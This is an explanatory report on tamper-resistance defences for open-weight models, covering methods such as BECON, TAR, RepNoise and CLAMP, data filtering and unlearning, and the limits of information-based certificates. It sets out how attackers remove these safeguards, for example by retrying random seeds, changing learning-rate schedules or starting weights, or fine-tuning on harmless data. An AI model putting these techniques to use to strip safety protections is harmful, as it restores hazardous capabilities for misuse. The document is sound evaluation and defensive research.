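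Changing the starting point also defeats those defences, but in the opposite way. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to 20 layers of each defended model with a multiplier of only 10, which sharpened the flat directions without making training unstable. RepNoise, which had withstood 510 steps, then failed after an average of 26. TAR, which had barely learned at the lowest learning rate, reached an average of 51% accuracy in 70 steps, although at least one run broke the model.

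The limit theorem matters most in the security setting, against determined attackers. In the safety setting, people run standard training software on the model as they downloaded it, so the assumption about the starting point is reasonable. SpecDef could stop these users from accidentally removing a safeguard. It could also stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that a training process happens to reward.

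However, SpecDef also stops harmless training, so ordinary users who want to fine-tune the model have a reason to merge the extra layers too.

In February, Rosati and colleagues suggested limiting the effect to particular kinds of data by aligning those data with chosen singular values. A July 2026 paper by Rosati and others, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, takes up this aim. In October, Rosati and colleagues said the guarantees in both papers hold under specified assumptions about the attack. A finite-sample guarantee accounts for the error from using a limited number of examples, but it normally still relies on the proxy-data assumption.

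### Promoting plateaus

Nguyen and colleagues try to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights as well as raise its condition number. They want it flat because an attacker can make rapid progress on a loss with a large condition number if the gradient is also large. They call the flat region a plateau and their method BECON.

They support the idea with a theorem that gives a minimum for the attacker's remaining loss. For $\kappa>2$ and a learning rate from $1/(\kappa h_{\max})$ up to $2/h_{\max}$,

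$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}^* \ge \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big) - \Big(\eta-\frac{1}{\kappa h_{\max}}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\Big)\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t-i)}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. (The paper starts the sum at $i=1$, but it has to include the first gradient, since the first step also lowers the loss.) A large condition number keeps the first term high, and small gradients keep the subtracted term low.

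Unlike the earlier results, this one can give a minimum number of steps the attacker needs. In the two-parameter example, starting at $v=1$ with a learning rate of 1, it proves the attacker needs at least 39 of the 230 steps. But the sum includes gradients from the whole training run, and if they are large enough, the right-hand side is negative and the bound proves nothing. The theorem also assumes gradient descent on the full dataset and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, neither of which holds for ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

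Under those assumptions, the loss can plateau far above its minimum only if it curves very little in some direction, because it can exceed its minimum by at most $\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2/(2h_{\min})$. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the harmful loss is 4 above its minimum, $h_{\min}$ can be at most 0.00125.

BECON creates the plateau with a penalty like Booster's, using a simulated harmful step of fixed length $\rho$. For a short step, the fall in harmful loss is about

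$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h\Big(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\rVert}\Big) \approx \rho\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\rVert,$$

so reducing it makes the gradient smaller. The penalty gives more weight to examples whose loss changes most.

Calculating the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values would take too much computation for a large model, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each. It uses the largest and smallest squared gradient lengths as stand-ins for those singular values, and trains the model to widen the gap between them. This partly conflicts with the plateau penalty, which shrinks the gradient for the whole batch, because widening the gap enlarges the gradient for one group. Both can succeed if the gradients of different groups partly cancel.

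The plateau penalty seems to account for most of the reduction in harmful responses. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school mathematics problems with 20% harmful data, as a customer of a fine-tuning service might. Harmful responses fell from 23.9% with ordinary safety training to 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau penalty alone, and 3.7% with both.

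They also tested an open-weight attacker who trains only on harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses as the attacker trains for longer.

| Passes through the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON gave by far the best protection against short attacks, but after 100 passes all three models were about equally harmful. A higher learning rate also weakened BECON's protection. Nguyen and colleagues say their theorem predicts this, because the minimum it guarantees shrinks with more steps and larger learning rates. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. They also warn that BECON may protect less well against harmful behaviour unlike the proxy data.

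In a shorter test, BECON did better at keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model. Nguyen and colleagues used another method to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on some of the removed material. After three passes, its error rate on biosecurity questions had fallen from 74% to 49%, but with BECON added it was still 74%.

BECON made the Llama model moderately worse for ordinary users. It lowered accuracy by about half a point on MMLU and by four to five points on two other general tests, but raised it on a test of truthfulness. After harmless fine-tuning, the BECON model classified news articles better than the original did, but was slightly worse at mathematics.

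The choice of optimiser also affects how much a plateau slows an attack. If a defence made every harmful gradient 1,000 times smaller without changing its direction, plain gradient descent would take steps 1,000 times smaller. Adam would hardly slow down, because it divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. The open-weight attacks on BECON used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, so BECON's resistance to short attacks must come from more than small gradients. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent and does not explain what else is responsible.

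## Experiments that break one assumption at a time

Developers usually test a defence against attacks similar to the ones they designed it for. Three studies tested existing defences after changing one part of the attack, such as the order of the training examples, the length of training or the starting weights. The change usually removed much of the protection, but some survived in a few cases.

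### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two defences, TAR and RepNoise. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, and RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful examples towards random noise. They attacked the models that each defence's developers had released, using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack the developers said their defences could resist. They also asked both groups of developers to confirm that their reimplementations of the methods were correct.

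The simplest change was to the random seed, a number that sets the order of the training examples. The original tests of RepNoise always used the same order, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 model after the same attack.

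They then reran three attacks from the TAR paper. Before any attack, the TAR model answered about 25% of the biosecurity questions correctly, the same as guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks had no effect and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, the best of five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%. The original figures were within the range of the new results, so they were reproducible, but they did not show how much the outcome could vary.

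If each run succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker's chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that works only 30% of the time therefore has an 83% chance of working at least once in five runs.

Averaging over different attacks can also hide a failure. Tamirisa and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning largely defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks in the first version of their paper used LoRA. Suppose those two raised a model's score to 60% and the other 26 left it at 30%. The average would be about 32%, so the defence would look successful even though anyone using LoRA could break it.

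Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in the first version of the TAR paper, but only to "hundreds of steps" in the published version.

### Software, schedules and prompts

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used program from Hugging Face. Attacks on both defences became more reliable, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. An error in the original RepNoise code may explain part of the difference. That code trained the model to predict the prompts and the padding (filler that makes all examples the same length) as well as the harmful responses, so only part of the training went toward producing harmful responses. The new code corrected this but also changed how the model generated its responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training program.

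The original RepNoise tests were also flawed because about 75% of the test examples appeared in the data used to build the defence and attack it. Qi and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate datasets and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models after an attack.

Changing how the learning rate varies during training was particularly effective against TAR. In two of the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large for the first few steps and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates damaged the model, which would explain why the attacks sometimes failed. With a different learning-rate schedule, the jump largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy much more consistently. TAR may therefore have worked mainly by making the start of training unstable.

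Some of the hazardous knowledge was accessible without any training. The first released TAR model scored close to 25% when the tester gave it each question in the standard format and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had either GPT-4o or a person read the full responses.

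TAR's developers independently found that their data for preserving ordinary abilities had contained a lot of biology, and released a second version trained without it. The new model's accuracy did not rise when Qi and colleagues changed the prompt format. But they also used this model, at the developers' request, in their tests of seeds, software and schedules, so the correction did not prevent the failures in those tests.

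The second version also had more trouble answering harmless biology questions. When asked what microbiology is, it produced a string of unrelated words and code. Qi and colleagues measured the fluency of each model's answers to 100 such questions by how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict them. Perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, was 3.8 for the undefended model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the second's.

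The second TAR model also did worse on other tasks. It solved 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and scored about 11 points lower on MMLU. It complied with 32.2% of the harmful requests in one general test, while the undefended model complied with 22.2%. Training the model to resist relearning one kind of hazardous knowledge apparently weakened its refusals on other subjects.

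### Recovering harmful abilities with harmless data

Qi and colleagues broke the proxy-data assumption by attacking with data that contained no harmful examples. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. One set of examples taught the model an obedient persona, and another contained ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because training on them weakens refusals.

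For TAR, the training text was biology that the developers had wanted the model to keep learning from. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions largely recovered, and in some runs so did accuracy on chemistry and cybersecurity questions. The text might have taught the model some of the biology answers, but it could hardly have taught it about cybersecurity, so the training must have restored access to knowledge still in the weights.

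Qi and colleagues tested only two defences, each on one model. They do not conclude that the defences are useless, because some of the original attacks on TAR still failed in some runs. They advise stating precisely which attacks a defence covers, as manufacturers do with safes. A safe rated TL-15, for example, can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Training for longer

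Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker changes only the length of training. They applied six defences to four open-weight chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. The defences were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, which trains a model to keep its safeguards under small changes to its weights. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks, and ran 12 more on the undefended originals.

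Every attack made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples. The researchers saved the model at 21 points along the way and tested each copy on 1,000 new harmful prompts and 600 general multiple-choice questions. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to someone making the harmful request.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and an increase of 0.022 is of little use to an attacker. The average is therefore more informative about the defences than the fact that all 72 scores rose.

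The results were clearest for Llama 3.1. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 0.528 and the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, so the defences made almost no difference.

An attack could also improve a defended model's general ability. The attack with the highest learning rate raised the harmfulness score of the Llama 2 model defended with Vaccine from 0.013 to 0.393, and raised its accuracy on the general questions from 45.1% to 53.7%.

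In most of the defended runs, harmfulness had already risen during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The defences therefore often delayed the rise only briefly, and many would have failed against a considerably shorter attack. Zloczower and colleagues, by contrast, interpret the results as protection wearing off during continued training.

VAA on Zephyr was the main exception. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. However, its general accuracy was only 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model, and fell to 37.8% by the end of the attack at the highest learning rate. The developer would have had to release a much weaker model, so VAA does not meet the stability condition for an immunized model here.

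In some other runs, the attack damaged the model. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of VAA's version of Qwen3 peaked at 0.363 and then fell, and by then its general accuracy was near guessing. An attacker would do better to keep the copy from the peak, if it was still capable then. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin a model, but under attack its version of Zephyr lost only seven points of accuracy.

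Each attack in this experiment used a single random seed. Qi and colleagues found large differences between seeds, so small differences between two defences may be due to the choice of seed. The broad pattern is more reliable because it appeared on four models and at three learning rates, although all these runs used the same examples in the same order.

The results are also limited by how the researchers chose and built the defences. They adapted SAM-unlearning from a method for removing biosecurity knowledge, and they used the general questions both to choose settings for four of the defences and to measure the outcome. They did not test TAR, SEAM or any method based on removing harmful information. Vaccine and CTRAP were designed for fine-tuning services, but the researchers tested them against a harder attack than a customer's partly harmful dataset.

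### Measuring the protection that remains

Li and colleagues varied an attacker's data, training settings and starting weights separately. They tested four immunization methods: IMMA and MIMA for image generators, the condition-number method (CondNum) for image classifiers, and CLAMP for generators, classifiers and language models. CLAMP's developers intended it to withstand thousands of training steps. Chris Thomas co-wrote both this study and the CLAMP paper, so the study is not entirely independent of CLAMP.

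Li and colleagues measure protection with the similarity gap ratio, which the IMMA paper introduced:

$$\text{SGR} = 100\times\frac{U(M_{\text{prim}})-U(M_{\text{immu}})}{U(M_{\text{prim}})}.$$

$M_{\text{prim}}$ is the model before immunization and $M_{\text{immu}}$ is the immunized one. $U$ measures how well each performs the harmful task after the same attack. If the original model scores 0.60 and the immunized model scores 0.48, the ratio is 20. A ratio of zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative ratio means the immunized model learned the harmful task better. By the same formula, the six defended Llama 3.1 models in the previous experiment would have ratios between 0.2 and 2.5.

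For image generators, $U$ is the similarity between the model's pictures and reference pictures in an artist's style. Li and colleagues use three measures of similarity and average the ratios. After an ordinary attack on IMMA's protection of Van Gogh, the three ratios were 3.6, 21.4 and 27.9. Their average, 17.6, is not the percentage of attacks that IMMA stops. Even unrelated pictures have some similarity, so a defence can prevent recognisable imitation with a ratio far below 100. Sample pictures from attacks with ratios of around 20 miss the artist's style.

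The ratio is also an average over five points during training, so a defence can score well by slowing the attacker down at first. For example, CondNum had a ratio of 5.6 on a flower-recognition task, but by the end of the same attack the immunized classifier was slightly more accurate than the original (78.7% versus 78.1%).

### Changing the data, learning rate and starting weights

The table shows the results when Li and colleagues attacked image generators with one component changed. Each figure is a protection ratio averaged over five artists. The figures for the learning rate and starting weights come from the larger of the two changes the researchers tried.

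| Component changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Random noise in the pictures | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Pictures from a different generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Pictures altered using the immunized model's gradients | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| Different captions | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| New pictures, gradient-based alterations and captions together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

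A lower ratio could mean that the change had harmed the undefended model instead of helping the attacker, so Li and colleagues checked for this. When they changed the learning rate, the undefended models' similarity scores barely moved, while the immunized models' scores rose for every artist.

Changing several parts of the data together removed nearly all of IMMA's protection of the artist Kelly McKernan, with the ratio falling from 23.57 to −1.53. The standard deviation between runs was 1.57, so the negative figure is only weak evidence that immunization helped the attacker.

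For IMMA, the captions mattered more than the source of the pictures. A likely reason is that immunization changed the weights in a way that amplified the model's response to the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, compared with 11 to 15 for other artists' names. The protection seems to depend more on the name than on the style itself.

Li and colleagues broke the assumption that the attacker starts with exactly the weights the developer released. They changed the starting weights with a reparameterization, which leaves a model's outputs the same but can change how it learns. For CLAMP, this had about as large an effect as changing the learning rate, but for IMMA the effect was smaller.

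MIMA lost its protection most completely. Li and colleagues tested it on four groups of two or three artists. The average ratio was 20.77 for the ordinary attack, 8.20 with different captions and −5.30 with a different learning rate. With the different learning rate, the immunized models imitated every artist in every group slightly better than the original models did.

Attacks on image classifiers also exposed assumptions about the optimiser and the data. The theory behind CondNum concerns gradient descent with one learning rate for all weights. When Li and colleagues used an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the ratio fell from 35.6 to 10.1 on vehicle photographs from the internet and from 5.6 to 0.9 on images of flowers.

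In another experiment, the defender had no real examples of the harmful task and built CondNum with synthetic pictures. An attacker then trained on real photographs in the ordinary way. The ratio was 6.5 for the vehicle photographs, compared with 35.6 when the defender had used real ones. For flowers, it was −5.0. This is a realistic problem for a developer who knows which capability to block but cannot collect good examples of it.

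Experiments on three small language models are harder to interpret. After an ordinary attack, the CLAMP models gave harmful responses to between 0.6% and 4.8% of requests. When the attacker's training requests also contained text optimised against the immunized model, the rates rose to between 60% and 82%.

However, CLAMP looked effective in the original test partly because the ordinary attack was weak even without a defence. For one of the three models, the harmful response rate with CLAMP was 1.2% and the protection ratio was 79.6, which implies a rate of only about 6% for the undefended model. When the attack used the optimised text, the rates were about 60% with CLAMP and 58% without it.

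### A defender who anticipates the change

A developer might respond to these results by simulating a wider range of attackers. Li and colleagues tried this in two simple ways. They built IMMA's protection with five different captions instead of one and, separately, with the attacker's new learning rate. The table gives the average ratios for the five artists, using the smaller of the two learning-rate changes.

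| Defence and change | Ordinary attack | Changed attack | Changed attack, defender anticipates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, captions | 20.0 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| IMMA, learning rate | 20.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| CLAMP, learning rate | 29.5 | 20.6 | 14.7 |

Neither approach restored the protection. All five captions contained the artist's name and the attacker's captions did not, so the defender had anticipated the wrong change of wording. The learning-rate result is more surprising because the defender had guessed the attacker's exact setting, yet CLAMP did worse than when the defender had not anticipated the change. Its results varied considerably between runs, however.

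These were simple adjustments to existing methods, and a defence designed to cover a range of learning rates might do better. In another case, Tamirisa and colleagues made TAR much more resistant to a two-stage attack by adding that kind of attack to its training. But TAR still failed when Qi and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule. Adding known attacks to the simulation can fix particular weaknesses, but the developer cannot assume that each addition will work or help against other attacks.

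### Where some protection remained

CLAMP kept more of its protection than IMMA under every change to the data. The combined data changes lowered its ratio for Kelly McKernan from 37.2 to 31.9, and different captions lowered its ratio for another artist, Tyler Edlin, only from 40.1 to 36.5. CondNum kept a ratio of 26.6 on the vehicle photographs when the attacker used the model's gradients to alter the pictures, but the same kind of attack pushed the ratio below zero on two of the other three tasks.

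These exceptions show that an attack's effect depends on the target as well as the method, but they do not show that the protected targets are safe. CLAMP's ratio for Tyler Edlin fell to 6.7 when the attacker changed the learning rate instead of the captions, and CondNum's ratio on the vehicle photographs fell to 10.1 with a different optimiser.

Li and colleagues covered five artists in most of their image experiments, and they also covered four classification tasks and three language models with at most about two billion parameters. For the classifiers, the attacker trained only a final layer. An attacker who trained the whole classifier would have more options, so these experiments may understate how easily they could overcome the defences.

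### The cheapest changes and the delay that survives

The three studies use different measures, so their results do not rank the assumptions exactly, but they give some idea of how much each change hinders an attacker.

Using a different learning rate, schedule or training program adds little or no computation. In the image experiments, changing the learning rate alone weakened IMMA's and CLAMP's protection more than all the data changes together. Changing the starting weights also takes very little computation, but the attacker has to know something about the model's structure or find a tool that makes the change.

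Trying several random seeds requires no expertise and multiplies the computation required by the number of runs. Qi and colleagues estimated that a typical attack on TAR takes about $9\times10^{17}$ operations. An H100 processor running at full speed could do this in about 15 minutes, so five attempts would take about 75 minutes. Real training runs are slower, but renting the hardware would still cost little.

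Training on harmless data took about three times as much computation in the TAR experiment, but it could save an attacker the much harder job of finding hazardous examples. The computation needed for longer training grows in proportion to the number of steps. Optimising pictures or text against a particular model takes extra computation and skill, and with IMMA it achieved less than rewriting the captions.

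The assumptions about seeds and training settings therefore take the least effort for an attacker to break. They are also among the easiest for a developer to check before release, since the developer can do the same runs with no more effort than an attacker. A defence that fails these tests does not need a more sophisticated evaluation.

Defences can still delay an attacker. If only one attack in five succeeds, an attacker needs five attempts on average. A defence can also make each successful attack longer, as TAR did in tests by Rosati and colleagues, where the fastest attack took 66 steps instead of ten. But even five times as many attempts, each with seven times as many steps, would require only 35 times as much computing. For a model of this size, that could turn a few minutes into a few hours.

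That delay may be more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Most ordinary users fine-tune a model once with standard settings and are not trying to find the run that does the most damage. A defence that holds in four runs out of five would protect most of them. But it would have to hold for the data those users have, and RepNoise lost much of its protection after training on 100 harmless examples.

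## Removing harmful information instead of modelling the attacker

The defences described so far rely on guesses about the attacker's data, loss, optimiser or starting weights. Another approach is to release a model that lacks hazardous knowledge. Every attacker might then have to put effort into teaching the model that knowledge, whatever method they use. Some developers try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, and others keep it out of the training data. Keeping it out has worked much better in experiments, but it does not guarantee protection against every attacker.

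### Turning activations into noise

RepNoise, which Rosati and others introduced in 2024, tries to remove harmful information from a model's activations. Zloczower and colleagues write the loss for this kind of defence as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha\,P(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta).$$

The first term keeps the model safe and useful. $P$ penalises useful structure in the activations on a set of harmful examples. Subtracting the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ trains the model to predict harmful responses badly. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

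For $P$, RepNoise uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of samples differ. Let $u$ and $u'$ be activations from harmful examples, $v$ and $v'$ random noise, and $k$ a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. The squared discrepancy is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)],$$

which is zero when the activations and the noise have the same distribution. The hope is that harmful training then has nothing useful to work with.

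But activations can look like noise and still contain information, just as a well-encrypted message looks random but contains the full text. This may be why the RepNoise model regained much of its tendency to answer harmful questions after Qi and colleagues trained it on 100 harmless examples.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. The simplest is gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on hazardous text. A common alternative is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It pushes the activations $h_\theta(x)$ on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector $u$, while keeping the activations on other text close to those of the original model $\theta_0$:

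$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{hazardous}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{other}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2.$$

If the first term reached zero, every hazardous text would produce the same activations, and nobody could use them to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Circuit breaking is similar, but makes the model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can consistently undo existing methods of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps. A common explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it from the weights. This is a reason to prevent the model from learning the material in the first place.

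### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

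The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier was applied to the documents the word list had flagged. The filter then removed only those also classified as hazardous, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5.0%. Running the word list and classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models reached that total by training on some of the text left after filtering more than once, so shorter training does not explain why they knew less.

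Always picking the longest answer to the WMDP biosecurity questions gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone before testing the models. In a second test, they measured the probability a model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test, and their general abilities showed no apparent decline.

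The main attack trained each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the documents that the word list came from. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times per model, twice with LoRA and twice updating all the weights. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout, for more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biosecurity scores.

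This attack is much longer than the 500 steps common in earlier work, but it is still small. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. All four runs used the same learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could cheaply train for longer, and that other attacks would probably recover more.

### When the prompt contains the information

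A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker could therefore connect such a model to a search engine instead of retraining it.

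Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts. But all the defences failed when fine-tuning was combined with supplying the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people don't need a language model to find hazardous information that is easy to search for. The model could still help them understand or combine what they find, so the availability of the information limits the harm the model adds but doesn't remove it.

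Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, trained without toxic and other harmful text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

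### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A skill that overlaps with ordinary work can be hard to filter out, as Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training, and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

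Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to find a way to run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

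The new training raised Kimi K3's score by 57 points when it included the security material and by 48 points when it did not. Most of the improvement evidently came from better general programming ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro also uses Kimi K3's base model, so anything the base model had learned about hacking remained.

The released model is still good at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares it with a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. The two models did about equally well, and no open-weight model had reached that level before. An attacker with Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore has little need to restore the missing 9.5 points.

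### Suppressing knowledge during training

A filter that removes only the most hazardous documents leaves related material behind, and the model may learn part of the subject from it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with unlearning during the original training. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents.

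They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many training tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The attacker used whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. The table shows the results for models with about one billion parameters.

| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 | 1.0 times |
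| Filtering documents, then RMU | 150,000 | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2,090,000 | 20.4 times |

Gradient ascent during training gave by far the most protection and hardly affected the model's predictions on general text. Its advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at one billion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models. Scale helped there too, as larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins and took more compute to retrain.

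Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 305 million tokens, but the two results use different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which probably takes far less data than learning to answer difficult questions. The models here were also smaller, and the subject was much broader.

### What mutual information measures

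These experiments cover only the attacks that the researchers ran. A developer would like to go further and prove that a model without harmful information must be slow to learn it. In their October 2026 paper on certificates, Rosati and colleagues ask whether such a proof is possible. They measure information by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log_2\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}.$$

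Suppose $V$ is the result of a fair coin toss and $U$ is a witness's report of it. If the witness is always right, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the witness is right 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits. If the witness is guessing, $p(u,v)$ equals $p(u)\,p(v)$ and every logarithm is zero, so the mutual information is zero.

For filtering, Rosati and colleagues use $I(D_H;\Theta)$, the information that the trained weights $\Theta$ contain about a harmful dataset $D_H$. It is zero if the filter removes the whole dataset and the remaining data are independent of it. For unlearning, they use $I(Y;Z)$, where $Y$ is the correct answer to a question and $Z$ is the model's internal representation of the question. It is zero if $Z$ cannot help anyone predict $Y$.

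A model with no information about a dataset can still know about the dataset's subject. For example, a model that has never seen a particular set of papers on viruses may have learned most of the relevant biology from textbooks.

### Why information cannot limit learning speed

A reparameterization can change how fast a model learns without changing its outputs. It also leaves both kinds of mutual information the same, because anyone who has the new weights can calculate the old ones, and vice versa.

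If a certificate (a proved lower bound on hitting time) depends only on a model's mutual information, it has to be the same for every version of the model that a reparameterization can produce, and it has to be true for all of them. Writing $\gamma(\theta)$ for the information and $T_g(\theta)$ for the versions,

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \inf_{g}\,\tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta); A).$$

The bound therefore cannot exceed the hitting time of the fastest version. The two-weight model in the discussion of curvature took 230 steps to train in one set of coordinates and one step in another. Both versions contain the same information, so a bound based on information alone could not guarantee more than one step for either.

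This would not matter if every version of a model with no harmful information were slow, but Rosati and colleagues give a counterexample with one weight, $a$. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer is $Y=X$, and the model's output is $Z=aX$. The developer releases the model with $a=0$, so its output is always zero and contains no information about the answer, which means $I(Y;Z)=0$.

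Since $X^2=1$, the attacker's loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX-Y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2.$$

This is the loss from the hitting-time example, so one step at a learning rate of 1 gives $a=1$, and the model answers every question correctly. The example also works for filtering if the developer adds a second weight for a harmless task and trains only that one. The harmful data then have no influence on either weight. Both measures of information are zero, but the attack still takes one step.

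A small change to the model gives the opposite result. Suppose the output is $Z=abX$ and the developer releases it with $a=b=0$. The information is again zero, but so is the gradient, because changing either weight alone has no effect, so gradient descent never changes the weights. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the information is also zero, but one step is enough for the attack to succeed. Zero information therefore doesn't show whether an attack will succeed in one step or never.

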